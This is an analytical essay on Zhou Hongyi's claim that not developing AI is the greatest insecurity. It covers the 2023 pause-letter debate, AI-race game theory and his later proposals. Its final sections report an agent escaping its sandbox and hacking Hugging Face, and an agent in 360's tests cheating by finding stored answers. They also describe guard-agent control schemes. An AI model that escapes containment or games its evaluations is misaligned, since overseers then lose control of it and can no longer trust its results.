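# Zhou Hongyi's argument that not developing AI is the greatest insecurity

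## What Zhou Hongyi said, when and to whom

Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎) is the founder and chairman of 360, one of China's best-known cybersecurity companies. On 30 March 2023 he wrote on the social network Weibo that the greatest risk to security is a lack of development. He was replying to the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that studies technological risks to humanity, which had just called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. His one-line reply (the 2023 statement) is an argument about national strength: a country that holds back on AI because it is dangerous faces the greater danger of falling behind.

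The institute's open letter (the pause letter) had more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. They asked all key developers to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The halt was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the halt, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general, only to step back from the race towards ever larger and less predictable models. Zhou defended AI development as a whole against their proposal, and his sentence does not make this distinction.

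### Zhou, 360 and the CPPCC

Before 360, Zhou founded the internet company 3721 and ran Yahoo's Chinese business. 360 beat the older Chinese vendors Rising and Kingsoft by giving its antivirus software away, according to *周鸿祎 从红衣斗士到平民英雄*, a 2014 profile in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). 360 earns advertising revenue from the free software and also sells security services and smart hardware. It listed in New York in 2011, and its shares now trade in Shanghai. In 2014 Zhou told his staff that 360 would stop trying to rival the internet giants and concentrate on security. In 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*, an October 2026 interview, he said that the company specialises in defence against state-level attacks and has caught about 60 hacking groups linked to foreign cyber forces.

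The US Commerce Department announced in May 2020 that it was adding 360 to its Entity List, effective 5 June. American firms need a licence to supply a listed company with goods or technology covered by US export rules. So when Zhou writes about China falling behind the United States, US export controls already restrict his company.

He also had a product to promote. On 29 March 2023, the day before the post, he demonstrated 360's language model at a security forum (Pandaily, *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model*). The model could reason a little but often got specific questions wrong. The next day, 360's shares rose as much as 10 percent, the exchange's limit, and closed up 2.4 percent (Yicai Global, 2023).

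Zhou also sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body, and was already a member of the previous committee in 2021. The CPPCC meets every March alongside the National People's Congress, China's legislature, in what are known as the Two Sessions. The 2025 agendas in *2025年全国“两会”精神专题学习* (2025), study material from 上海交通大学, a Shanghai university, show how the two bodies differ. The legislature examined the state budget, the national economic plan and an amendment to a law. CPPCC members heard reports on their standing committee's work and on the handling of the previous year's proposals, and attended the legislature's meeting without a vote. A member's proposal goes to the responsible ministry or agency, which has to answer it but may decline it. Zhou's proposals are therefore not binding, but they lead to press interviews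 with him each spring.

### The post of 30 March 2023

Three English-language newspapers reported the post: the state-run China Daily, in Liu (2023), *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*; the party tabloid Global Times, in *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023); and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, in Jiang, *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*.

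Zhou began with economics. He wrote that GPT would set off a new industrial revolution more important than the invention of the internet. It would sharply raise productivity and, with it, national competitiveness, so China had to catch up. He estimated that Chinese companies, including 360, were about two years behind GPT-4, and therefore concluded that it was "too early to worry" about the risks.

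He also claimed that the evolution of AI is no longer subject to individual will. The phrase is probably a translation of 不以人的意志为转移, a stock expression that Marxist textbooks apply to the objective laws of nature and history. If so, Zhou meant that AI's evolution is inevitable and that no person, however prominent, can stop it.

Jiang reported parts of the post that the two mainland papers left out. Zhou wrote that a moratorium would not hinder China from developing its own models. This follows from his estimate that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4, since the six-month pause would apply only to models above GPT-4's level. He also predicted that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might even evolve into a new species. He conceded that "no one has a definitive answer" to the security challenges AI would bring, but still ranked a lack of development as the greater risk.

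Zhou had said most of this, including the case for catching up, before the pause letter. On 25 March he spoke at the China Development Forum, hosted by a research centre of China's cabinet, and China Banking News reported nearly the same points: a new industrial revolution, a gap of two to three years, consciousness somewhere between GPT-6 and GPT-8, and "unpredictable security challenges". Earlier that month, Jiemian's *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech* reported that he had called ChatGPT the arrival of an "AI era" and used his CPPCC proposal to ask for open-source large-model projects. ("Large model", 大模型, is the usual Chinese term for large language models and similar general-purpose systems.) The letter seems to have prompted the sentence about security and the remark about individual will.

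On 6 April, several other leading Chinese technology firms told China Daily (2023) that they did not want a pause or slowdown either. But Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the letter. He told 沈 (2023), of the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao, that companies were all building large models but few talked about preventing the risks. He thought a six-month pause was necessary and probably too short.

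### The wording

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. Safety means that a system does not harm people through error or through behaviour its makers failed to foresee. Security means protection from adversaries, such as burglars, hackers or foreign states. 360 is an *anquan* company in the security sense. The signatories of the pause letter worried a good deal about the safety of systems that their own makers cannot understand or control. Zhou answered them with a sentence about *anquan*, which an English translator has to render as one or the other, and all three newspapers chose "security".

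For the 2023 statement, that choice fits the reasons Zhou gave, productivity and competitiveness, which concern a country's standing against its rivals rather than whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

The English versions of the key sentence also differ from each other. Liu paraphrases Zhou as saying that not developing these models would be the biggest risk to security, because of the industrial revolution they will bring. Global Times quotes him in the first person, saying that although he works in security, he believes "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". This is a much broader claim, because it covers development in general rather than one technology.

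Neither paper prints the Chinese. The best clue is a third English version, "non development is the biggest insecurity", from Yuan's *Dialogue with Zhou Hongyi*, an undated interview with NetEase Technology that survives in a stiff machine translation. This translates back into Chinese almost word for word as 不发展是最大的不安全, though the Weibo post may have differed from this reconstruction by a word or two. If it is roughly right, the verb is *fazhan* (发展), which Chinese speakers use of an economy, an industry or a country. For building a model in a laboratory they would more naturally say *yanfa* (研发). The broad reading of Global Times therefore looks closer to the original than Liu's narrow one. *Fazhan* and *anquan* are also the two nouns in the official formula of coordinating development and security, which 节, in *理论视野下的安全与发展*, traces through party documents, so Zhou was using a pair of words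 that his Chinese readers already knew from policy.

### Where the sentence returns

The NetEase interview is the only other documented use of the sentence. Zhou compares China with GPT-4 in it, so it dates from mid-March 2023 at the earliest, and probably from that year. It is unclear whether it came before or after the Weibo post. The interviewer asked why 360 was building its own large model. Zhou gave the sentence as his first reason, adding that AI is an industrial revolution and that one cannot give up on it over some safety issues. His second reason, which does not appear in the newspaper reports of the post, was that a company that does no research on large models has to treat them as a black box, and nobody can fix what they do not understand. 360 therefore had its security staff learning how the model works while its developers built it.

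In the interview, *anquan* is closer to "safety", because the problems Zhou discusses are with the model itself. On Weibo, he had argued that developing AI protects the country by making it strong. He now adds that it protects people from AI, because engineers learn to secure AI by building it. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

Two uses, probably within a few months of each other, are thin support for calling the line a slogan. What did recur, before many audiences, is the thinking around it:

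- On 18 May 2023 Zhou told the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin that large models would bring a new industrial revolution and that China had to catch up for the sake of productivity, according to China Daily's *360 Security Group founder* (2023).
- On 13 June 2023, at the launch of 360's chatbot, he said that Chinese models had drawn level with GPT-3.5 and were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination", as Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, reported. Li, covering the launch for the news site Jiemian, has him taking back the two-year estimate outright. It had lasted eleven weeks.
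- In February 2024, shortly before that year's Two Sessions, he said that Chinese firms could narrow the gap with the United States within one or two years, as Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024) reported, and granted that a Chinese model surpassing GPT-4 across the board would be difficult for the time being.
- In March 2024, as a CPPCC member, he told reporters that the contest over general-purpose large models was no longer purely technological. China should attend to the *anquan* of its models early, he said, so as not to face limits in future international competition. The remark is in 360's *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, the company's own collection of his interviews.
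- In November 2024, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he described large models as the engine of a new industrial revolution and named computing chips and data as China's constraints, in an interview with 任 and 杨 (2024), *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*. The conference had just elected him a chair of its new AI committee, the only entrepreneur to get such a post.
- In March 2025, again as a CPPCC member, he called the development of large models vitally important and asked for flexible regulation, according to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025).
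- On 29 May 2025 he told a forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian bloc that includes China and Russia, that regulators should protect the public and still leave room for innovation. 古 (2025), in *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战*, also has him describing security problems as a key bottleneck for the AI industry.
- In July 2026, at the World AI Conference, he spoke of agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks by themselves, as a "new species", and said that AI must stay safe, trustworthy, reliable and controllable. 东方财富网's *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026* (2026) carries the remarks.
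- In October 2026 he told 钛媒体 that loss of control over AI, meaning systems that act against the intentions or limits of the people responsible for them, is certain. He still distrusted calls for a brake. American companies press the accelerator while they shout for the brake, he said, and he compared their appeals for regulation to a nuclear club pushing non-proliferation on latecomers.

These statements reword the 2023 sentence, some only loosely. The early ones mostly repeat its economic half. Zhou had warned that too little development makes a country insecure, and from 2024 he also warned that insecure models hold development back. By October 2026 he was describing the view that China should ignore the alarm and simply carry on as partly reasonable but one-sided.

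### The argument in premises

Zhou has not set his case out in steps. Assembled from the post and the NetEase interview, it runs as follows.

1. Large models decide a country's productivity and, through it, its national strength.
2. China is behind, so its own models are not yet the danger.
3. Others will not stop.
4. People can manage the risks while development continues.

Therefore China should push ahead with developing AI.

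## Why falling behind in AI is counted as a danger

The claim that large models decide a country's strength covers two dangers. A country that falls behind may end up poorer than its rivals, or its rivals may be able to break into its computer systems. Zhou based his argument on the economic danger in 2023, but by June 2026 he was basing it on the danger of cyberattacks, which makes his case much stronger.

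### Economic weakness

In 2023, Zhou argued that large models affect productivity, and that productivity affects competitiveness. He did not explain how losing markets would lead to insecurity in the sense of exposure to adversaries. His Chinese readers could fill that gap with a familiar slogan, 落后就要挨打 ("those who fall behind get beaten"), which recalls the country's defeats by industrial powers in the nineteenth century.

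He repeated the line in May 2023, in an interview with the Chinese-language edition of Global Times. He said AI would bring some safety problems, such as poisoned training data, but that the greatest insecurity is not developing AI (最大的不安全是不发展AI; 张 and 杨 2023, *环球时报专访AI业内人士*). The line has at least three documented uses, and here it refers to AI rather than development in general.

The best objection to the economic argument comes from Zhou's own later remarks. In November 2024 he said that general-purpose models, which had excited him the year before, reach only the level of an undergraduate, not a specialist. *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path* (Zheng, 2024) reports his view that only giants such as Alibaba and Baidu needed to follow OpenAI, and that everyone else should build specialised models that a client can run on one or two graphics cards. In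 July 2026, citing a Morgan Stanley review of five technological revolutions, he argued that toolmakers do well early but that the largest profits go to whoever rebuilds a business around the tools. He also said that chips, computing power and large models were becoming utilities like water and electricity, according to 中华网's *周鸿祎：AI竞争规则正发生巨变* (2026). If he is right, a country can trail at the frontier and still collect most of the gains.

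Those who see falling behind as a danger reply that a country can buy AI like electricity only if others will sell it. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) describes how American companies are closing off distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's output, while the US government restricts advanced chips. 祁 also thinks a lead may now reinforce itself, because the strongest models help build their successors. He cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because the company uses AI so heavily in its own research. He grants that nobody has yet shown a lasting difference in the speed of progress between the United States and China.

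So the economic argument supports using AI widely, and perhaps building it domestically. It gives much weaker support to racing to build the most capable model, which is the only thing the pause letter proposed stopping.

### Exposure to attack

On 24 June 2026 Zhou opened 360's annual security conference with a speech about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws by itself. Anthropic had restricted access to it. Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said it had already created a new form of strategic deterrence.

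Zhou said that attackers and defenders had stayed in balance for thirty years because serious flaws are hard to find, and only a few experts and state teams could find them consistently. He argues that AI makes the search fast and cheap, so large numbers of flaws that went unnoticed for years will come to light, and the side that finds them first will have the advantage.

Zhou called the danger for China a "second one-way transparency". The first was the long period when foreign state hackers were inside Chinese networks undetected, a problem 360 spent twenty years working on. This time the opponent is also faster and more numerous, because it can run many copies of an AI agent while the defenders rely on a few human analysts. In 钛媒体's summary, a country without equal capability is visible to an opponent it cannot see. On this argument, China needs its own Mythos to find and repair its flaws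 before anyone else finds them.

This security argument supplies the step that was missing in 2023 and answers the objection that China could buy what it needs. Zhou pointed out that the United States had put Mythos into an alliance called Glasswing to protect its own critical infrastructure. Some of that work would also help China, since a repair to widely used software protects every user who installs it. But American defenders have little reason to search for flaws in the operating systems and office software that only Chinese institutions run. The makers of those systems were among the first partners in the defence programme Zhou announced.

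Zhou's argument has two difficulties. First, a tool that finds flaws in one's own software can also find them in other people's, so Washington would see a Chinese Mythos built for defence much as Zhou sees the American one. Second, Zhou had a product to sell, and 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026) carries his speech as company publicity. He said that China should not copy the foreign approach of relying on sheer computing power but should combine models, expert experience and databases of known flaws into a system of agents. He then presented a 360 product that he said already matched Mythos. If it does, China has closed the dangerous gap without catching up at the frontier, and the speech gives no reason to race there. If it does not, the need he describes is real but his remedy is unproven.

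### Two years behind

In 2023, Zhou cited the gap with the United States both as a reason to hurry and as a reason not to worry yet. Bi Qi, chief expert at China Telecom, gave the second argument some support at the time. He told the Chinese-language Global Times that ChatGPT reasoned far worse than people and had no drive of its own. He said it was far too early to consider a pause, and that Chinese industry had five to ten years to prepare for the economic shock.

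Zeng Yi, who had signed the pause letter, disagreed about the time available. He told Shen that generative models were developing so quickly that potential risks could become real within weeks. Six months seemed short to him, but much better than no preparation.

Zeng worried that fabricated information would destroy trust and that people would hand decisions to tools that cannot bear responsibility for them. He thought the models of 2023 only looked intelligent, and he was not predicting a machine that outwits humanity. A model two years behind GPT-4 can do the kind of harm he described, and some of it had already happened. Zhang Weiqiang of the AI security firm RealAI told the same newspaper that criminals were using chatbots to write targeted phishing emails. Zhou could fairly answer that such harms do not justify stopping an industry. But then "too early to worry" covers only the catastrophic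 risks, and that is hard to reconcile with his own earlier warning. Shi (2023) reports in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* that, five weeks before the post, Zhou said ChatGPT would probably develop a self-awareness that threatens the human race in two to three years. If an American system went wrong on that scale, being behind would not protect China.

Regulators must also judge when it is no longer too early to act. Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, described the Collingridge dilemma to Wen Hui Bao: before a technology exists, regulators cannot foresee its effects, and once it exists, acting is often too late or too expensive. Liang was fairly optimistic, though he worried about the speed of AI. He said carmakers fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale and were still adding safety features a century later.

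Zhou's estimates of the gap have changed a lot since then. In May 2023 he still put it at about two years, and rated many Chinese models at 60 or 70 points against 100 for GPT-4. He also thought foreign technology controls were unlikely to stifle Chinese large models. In June he withdrew the two-year figure. By November 2024 he told Zheng that the gap was smaller than people commonly thought and lay mainly in computing power, because of the limits on chips. In October 2026 he told 钛媒体 that Chinese models, helped by distillation and some engineering breakthroughs, had reached at least the threshold of the world's first rank, but that computing power was still the bottleneck.

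Outside measurements are less favorable to Chinese models, though they still show a smaller gap than before. 祁 cites the research group Epoch AI, which finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and at times by about four. On the latest index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with a score of 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version of the index, and part of the drop comes from harder engineering and research tasks that Artificial Analysis added in late October.

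Zhou's earlier claim that it was too early to worry about losing control of AI is now weak. On his own timetable, Chinese companies would reach GPT-4's level around March 2025, so the claim could only hold until about then. More importantly, the harm a model can do depends on its abilities, not its ranking, so a country that stays seven months behind will pass every dangerous threshold seven months late. Seeing the leader's accidents first is some help, but that is a reason to use the seven months to prepare. Zhou now calls loss of control certain and no longer says it is too early to worry about it.

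### Would others stop?

Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech technology firm iFlytek, was among the Chinese executives who rejected a pause. She said at the Boao Forum, an annual business conference, that once technology advances "there is no way to stop or reverse it", though she wanted AI to be safe and controllable. Shen Dou of Baidu said Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much. China Daily reported both remarks, along with the economist Justin Yifu Lin's advice to embrace the change. Jin Xianmin, a quantum researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Global Times that nobody should call a halt to technological progress.

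Other Chinese scientists and founders signed. *Halting AI* (Das, 2023) names Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, who thought that "we only have a few years", and Chen Yongli, founder of the start-up Edgenesis. Opinion was divided, but remarks from the large companies building the models show that they would not stop first. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they would stop if the Americans did, which is the question that matters for Zhou's premise.

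Das suspected the signers of wanting time to catch up, since China lacked the chips to beat GPT-4. The American counterpart of Zhou's argument is that a pause would let China win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. It predicts that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. Zhou, by contrast, sees proposals for a pause as an attempt to keep latecomers out and bring harsher American sanctions on China. Each side takes the other's refusal to stop as its reason for not stopping. Both are right about what the other is doing, but that is little evidence of what either would do under an agreement it could verify.

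Events in the autumn of 2026 gave mixed signs of restraint on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in late September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures fall some way short of stopping AI development. On 2 October, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

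Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, called a zero-sum attitude to AI safety short-sighted and asked for coordination and oversight across borders. 中华网's *专家称AI安全投入远远不够* (2026) reports that he had signed a 2024 statement of red lines that AI must not cross, including self-replication and deception, and feared that some systems had already crossed a few of them.

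The clearest evidence against the premise is an American proposal of 30 November 2026, in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment.

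Zhou would probably call OpenAI's position another case of shouting for the brake with a foot on the accelerator, since OpenAI has not offered to stop alone. But it has said that it would accept limits if its rivals did, so the claim that "others will not stop" is too strong. The evidence supports only the claim that others will not stop by themselves, and a country that believes this has reason to negotiate as well as to build.

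### A worked example

How strongly the premises support the conclusion depends on how building AI changes the chance of catastrophe. The example below uses invented numbers for China's payoffs and leaves out catastrophe for now.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| China pauses | 3 | 0 |
| China builds | 4 | 2 |

On these numbers, China should build AI whether or not its rival does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses and 2 rather than 0 if the rival builds. If the rival has the same payoffs, both build and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from a joint pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is roughly the situation Zhou describes.

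Now suppose a catastrophe would lower China's payoff by 20, whoever causes it. If the rival builds, let *a* be the chance of catastrophe when China pauses and *b* the chance when China builds too. Pausing is worth 0 − 20*a* and building is worth 2 − 20*b*, so building is better only if China's effort adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk (*b* − *a* < 0.10). If the rival pauses, China gets 3 by pausing too and 4 − 20*q* by building alone, where *q* is the chance that China's programme ends in catastrophe. Building is then better only if *q* is below 5%.

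A country that is behind easily meets the 10-point condition. If the rival's programme alone carries a 10% risk and a Chinese programme two years behind adds 2 points, building gives 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 and pausing gives −2, so China should build. Once China has nearly caught up, its own models are powerful enough to cause the catastrophe, and the rival cuts its testing short under pressure. If this adds 15 points, building gives 2 − 5 = −3 and pausing still gives −2. With the same payoffs, China should now pause even though its rival does not. Zhou's conclusion was easier to defend in 2023, when he thought China was two years behind, than it is with China close to the first rank.

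In the middle range, for example if building adds 7 points in either case, China should build if its rival builds and pause if its rival pauses. The right choice then depends on what the rival will do and whether China can verify it.

The thresholds are only as reliable as the assumed payoffs. The payoff of 0 for falling behind expresses Zhou's first premise. If falling behind were a little less bad, worth 1 instead of 0, the 10-point margin would shrink to 5. Treating a catastrophe as a loss of 200 instead of 20 cuts both thresholds to a tenth, and anyone who thinks AI could kill everybody will want an even larger figure.

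The rival's own risk, *a*, does not affect the comparison, because China suffers it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its model on this point. If a catastrophe would harm every player equally whether they wait or deploy, even an enormous one deters nobody from deploying. That holds as long as a player's own restraint does not change the odds of catastrophe, which is a natural assumption for a distant follower but much less plausible for a near-equal.

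### What close races do to safety

The example assumes that a close follower adds more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives a version of this from a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, where 1 means full precautions. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for a team as a disaster.

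If all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level (up to the maximum of 1) that the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. The follower never wins in this model, but its closeness makes the race more dangerous.

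*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, they spend less time at each level of capability, so safety researchers have less time to learn how to handle that level before the next one arrives.

Catching up shortens the leader's lead, so the leader can take fewer safety precautions if it wants to stay ahead. Zhou's argument leaves out this drawback. Taken literally, his claim that not developing AI is the *greatest* insecurity implies that a rival's success is at least as bad as an AI disaster, which puts enmity (*e*) at 1 or above. In the model, holding this belief makes disaster more likely. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects.

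Their model leaves out a lot, since the teams race only once and cannot pause or make a deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, the firms race endlessly when the risk is low but not when it is high, so fear can restrain them after all.

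The two models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and his colleagues found that racers generally take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams at full enmity, and capability varying over the same range as safety, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows either team's capability, and two thirds if both teams know both. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Openness between Washington and Beijing could therefore make an unrestrained race worse, but the two governments would need it for any agreement to slow down.

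## How Zhou proposes to manage AI risks while development continues

Zhou's fourth premise is that people can manage the risks of AI while they keep developing it. He gave it almost no support in the 2023 statement, where he conceded that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problem. Since then he has made yearly proposals to the Chinese state and described a technical scheme in which AI systems guard other AI systems. He has also changed his mind about what the danger is.

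### Proposals to the state, 2024 to 2026

Zhou's first advice was for companies. In June 2023, he told a World Internet Conference forum in Shandong that large models stay safe and controllable if companies use them only as assistants. 經濟通, a Hong Kong financial news agency, reported that he compared the model to a co-pilot, which helps while a person's will plays the key part in the decision. A model used this way can do harm only through a person who follows its advice, but the work is slower because somebody has to read and approve what the model produces.

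At the Two Sessions of March 2024, Zhou asked the state to draft security standards for large models and evaluate their security to prevent people from misusing or exploiting them. In China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024), he names mostly dangers that come from people, including the use of realistic fakes for fraud and of AI as a weapon against a country's political and national security systems. He did not mean the standards to slow anyone down. In the same interview, he pointed to the Pentagon's closer cooperation with OpenAI and said that China had to plan ahead to lead in AI because it "matters to the country's fate". Of all his proposals, this one is still the closest to the common rules and outside checks that the signatories of the pause letter wanted. How close it is depends on whether a model that fails its evaluation must stay off the market, which the published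 summary does not specify.

In March 2025 Zhou asked regulators to tolerate a moderate amount of "hallucination", a model's invention of facts, and to let companies correct ordinary mistakes before punishing them. He hoped that more firms would then repeat the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He argued in Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025) that "a model without hallucinations wouldn't be intelligent", since the same capacity for unexpected connections helps researchers imagine new drug molecules. He granted that invented facts could be a security risk in policymaking or legal interpretation. Companies can reduce these errors by having the model check its answers against professional databases and current online information. He also asked for policies to support leading firms that offer "security plus AI".

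Two months later, at the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation forum, Zhou recommended that AI regulators follow the "safe harbour" principle of the early internet, 古 reports. That principle generally shielded a website from liability for its users' uploads if it removed unlawful material once notified. AI regulators would set common technical standards and minimum safety requirements, and forgive ordinary errors that come from the nature of the technology. This works reasonably well for a chatbot that invents a court case, because the company can correct the answer, but it works badly for agents. Zhou warned in the same speech that an agent might send an important email by mistake or halt a production line, and correcting the agent afterwards does not undo either error.

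His 2026 proposals were mostly about agents. He asked government departments to lead in building public platforms where small and medium-sized companies could develop agents cheaply. According to China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026), he also wanted support for companies with both security and AI skills to build "security agents" that deal with software flaws and trace attacks. Operators of critical infrastructure and industrial networks would use these agents first.

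In 2024 Zhou mainly asked the state to test models, and by 2026 he was mainly asking it to support the companies that make defences against AI models. None of his published proposals would limit what a developer may build.

### From consciousness to goals

In 2023 Zhou expected the danger to come from a machine becoming conscious, which he predicted would happen between GPT-6 and GPT-8. He stopped treating consciousness as a condition for danger in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a security test. The model used a software flaw to break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 求是网, the website of the Communist Party's theoretical journal, noted that some people in China thought the model had become conscious, while others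 thought the incident was a publicity stunt.

Zhou describes the OpenAI agent's escape as a "goal-driven" loss of control, in which the agent had no self-awareness or malice but nobody could predict what it would do. In 凤凰网科技's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI智能体逃逸事故* (2026), he also says agents pose ten times the risk that models do, a figure that looks more rhetorical than measured.

In his October interview with 钛媒体, Zhou explained why he thinks loss of control is unavoidable. Developers give an agent a goal because it is useless without one. They train the underlying model by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, so the model tends to pursue its goal by whatever means work. Developers then add moral training, but Zhou thinks this fails when the goal is strong enough, much as well-dressed citizens in a disaster film start looting once the food runs out. In 360's own tests, an agent found the answers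 stored elsewhere on the disk and used them to cheat. One step of a ten-step task may conflict with human interests even if the task itself is harmless. Zhou considers misuse by criminals and random error to be separate problems that are easier to handle.

The mechanism is plausible, but he overstates it by attributing the tendency to every large model. Cheating on a test doesn't show that a system's moral training would also fail when lives are at stake. But his conclusion requires a much weaker claim. 环球网 reported in April 2026 that he expects China to have some ten billion agents within three to five years. Suppose each had a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping control in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none escaped that year would be about *e*<sup>−10</sup>, or 0.005%. With so many agents, some loss of control is practically certain even if nearly all of them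 behave well.

Zhou said that loss of control is "not a lie", but he still believes that American companies exaggerate and make many of the details sound more mysterious than they are. He joked that a firm is now embarrassed to say it has reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he says the companies now define as AI that outdoes ordinary people) unless one of its models has escaped control or done some hacking. He also suspects that the companies' calls for regulation are partly meant to hold back latecomers. However, he rejected some Chinese commentators' view that the alarm is a "Star Wars 2.0", a reference to the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which in a popular account tricked the Soviet Union into ruinous spending.

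This position is consistent, since a company can exaggerate a real danger. It doesn't establish how large the danger is, and Zhou admitted that people in China have to infer that from news reports, papers and their own experiments. He guessed that if AI becomes good at improving itself, many of today's stories could come true in two or three years. In February 2023, he also gave two or three years for ChatGPT to become a threat to humanity.

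### Using models to govern models

Zhou's technical proposal is to use models to govern models. In 2025 he wrote the phrase as 以模制模, with a character that means "restrain", but he now writes 以模治模, with a homophone that means "govern". The phrase covers two tasks that his talks tend not to separate. One is protecting computer networks from attackers, which is *anquan* in the sense of security. The other is keeping a company's own agents from doing harm, which is closer to safety.

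360 has two products for the first job. 图龙锋 (Tulongfeng), the company's counterpart to Mythos, searches software for flaws. 仪天阵 (Yitianzhen) is built on the assumption that the enemy is already inside the network, and uses a large group of agents to detect, check and respond to threats around the clock. Zhou told 马, of the Chinese-language Global Times, that the search for flaws could favour defenders. Security companies have always assumed that nobody can remove all the flaws from a large program, he argued, but if AI removes half of them and cannot find the rest, hackers may not find the rest either. This argument holds only as long as the attackers' AI is no better at finding flaws than the defenders'.

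The second job is the one that matters for loss of control. Put together from his remarks between June and October 2026, it works like this:

1. The company runs each agent in a separate virtual machine or a cloud "office", away from the internal network, and allows it only approved tools and skills.
2. While the agent works, guard agents observe it, and the system keeps a record that people can audit.
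3. If the agent oversteps its limits, the controls make it possible to intervene, block the action or shut down the whole sandbox.
4. Afterwards, people assess the results, correct the mistakes and retrain the agent.

The isolation proposal comes from 钛媒体's report on 360's June conference. The demand for controls that allow auditing, intervention and blocking comes from a September speech covered by 证券时报, a financial newspaper. Zhou has not made clear whether the guard or an employee operates the switch in the third step.

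In 2023, Zhou advised that a person should decide before anything happened, but he has since given people a smaller role. In June 2026 he told reporters that AI would not fully replace staff because somebody has to clean up after its mistakes, according to 杨 (2026), in *周鸿祎：AI不能完全取代人，AI出错后还是需要人去收拾烂摊子*. In September, he told a satellite navigation conference that network defence had to move from large numbers of staff to "self-driving", 新浪网 reported. A month later he described an AI-native business as one in which AI completes a whole cycle of work without depending on people. There is a good reason for the change, since an attacker's agents run around the clock and a defence that waits for human approval will usually be too late. But it gives up human approval before action, which he had called the key to keeping models under control.

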